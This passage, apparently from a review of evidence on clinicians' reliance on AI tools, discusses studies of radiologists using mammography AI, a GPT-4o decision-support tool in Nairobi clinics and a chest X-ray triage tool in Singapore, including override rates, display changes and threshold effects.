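The survey question was also about trust, which isn't the same as influence. A radiologist might look again because of an alert, see the bleed and change her mind, yet feel she had trusted her own eyes. The radiologists interviewed in Thailand described using AI this way. The difference between trust and influence is also a reason not to explain discounting by distrust alone, since few of Agarwal's radiologists thought their AI was inaccurate.

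Readers may be more sceptical of AI than of colleagues. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the right decision after a wrong first opinion when that opinion came from AI rather than a person. But the AI's errors may have been easier to spot. Second readers also dismissed a few cancers that the AI had correctly flagged.

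Self-reports are probably least reliable when the AI's result is negative. A radiologist who rejects a false mark has examined something specific and is likely to remember doing so, but one who searches an unmarked scan slightly less carefully may not notice.

### Records from tools in use

Published records of what clinicians do with AI are scarce. *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains* reviewed 50 studies, and only four reported how often clinicians overrode alerts. The rates ranged from 12% to 38%.

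Eisemann and colleagues' unusually large study analysed data from 461,818 women. Besides the alerts, the software tagged the least suspicious mammograms "normal". Radiologists read these in a median of 16 seconds, compared with 30 seconds for mammograms with neither a tag nor an alert. They might have read them faster even without the tag, because the AI was selecting easy cases.

The AI assessed every mammogram, but radiologists using their ordinary software did not see its tags when they read the images. The table makes a more useful comparison between mammograms the AI classified as normal, separating those that at least one radiologist read with the AI software from those that none did.

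| Mammograms the AI classified as normal | AI software used | Ordinary software only |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Sent to a consensus conference | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Recalled for further tests | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Cancers found per 10,000 | 1.3 | 2.3 |

Radiologists found fewer cancers when they used the AI software, so the tag may have made them less careful. But they sent just as many women to a consensus conference, which counts against that explanation. The cancer rates come from only 20 and 25 cases, so the difference could easily be due to chance or to differences between the women. Even if the tag caused the whole difference, radiologists would have missed about 16 cancers because of it, compared with the 204 they found after accepting alerts.

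The radiologists also chose which software to use, and the tag influenced their choice. Some read the "normal" mammograms in the AI software, then switched to their ordinary software for the rest. After adjusting for this, Eisemann and colleagues estimated that radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, with a similar recall rate. The developer updated the AI models three times during the study, but the main comparison combines results from all versions. Everyone who used the AI software had the same combination of tags and alerts, so the records can't show whether another display would have worked better.

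*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how a clinic network in Nairobi changed the display of a tool that uses GPT-4o to check clinicians' notes and decisions. An early version showed only red pop-ups for serious problems. When nothing appeared, clinicians waited in case a warning was still coming, so the developers added a green tick for "no concerns". They also added an optional yellow warning and made the tool less likely to show red warnings for incomplete patient histories.

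The network then gave the tool to about half of its clinicians and ran it for the others without showing them its warnings. At first, both groups left 35% to 40% of visits with an unresolved red warning. The rate later fell to 20% among clinicians who could see the warnings and stayed at about 40% among the others. But the network had also made the tool faster, adjusted its warnings, coached clinicians and shown them how they compared with their colleagues, so the fall can't be credited to the display alone.

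Independent physicians judged that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis. The physicians still found diagnostic errors in 20.5% of visits where the final diagnosis check was green, compared with 46.2% where it was red.

Kuang, Fong and colleagues (2026) report in *Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage* that a Singapore clinic lowered its AI's cut-off for an abnormal result from 0.15 to 0.10 before introducing it, to miss fewer abnormalities. The AI then flagged 69.8% of 587 X-rays. Doctors complained that it flagged too much, and they often waited for the radiologist's report. They found the heatmap useful for a single abnormality but confusing when it highlighted many areas.

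The doctors may have been right about the false alarms. In local testing at the new cut-off, the AI had a sensitivity of 93.2% and a specificity of 71.7%. At those rates, it would flag 69.8% of X-rays only if about 64% of patients had an abnormality, which seems high for primary care. The study didn't include a comparison with doctors using the old cut-off, so it can't show how much the change affected their decisions.

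*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that the threshold of Google's mammography AI needed adjusting when British screening services tried it at 12 sites. The AI's output played no part in patients' care, so the trial can't show how clinicians respond to a new threshold. Hospitals could learn more from routine software updates by introducing a new display at randomly chosen sites first, while keeping the model and its threshold the same everywhere.
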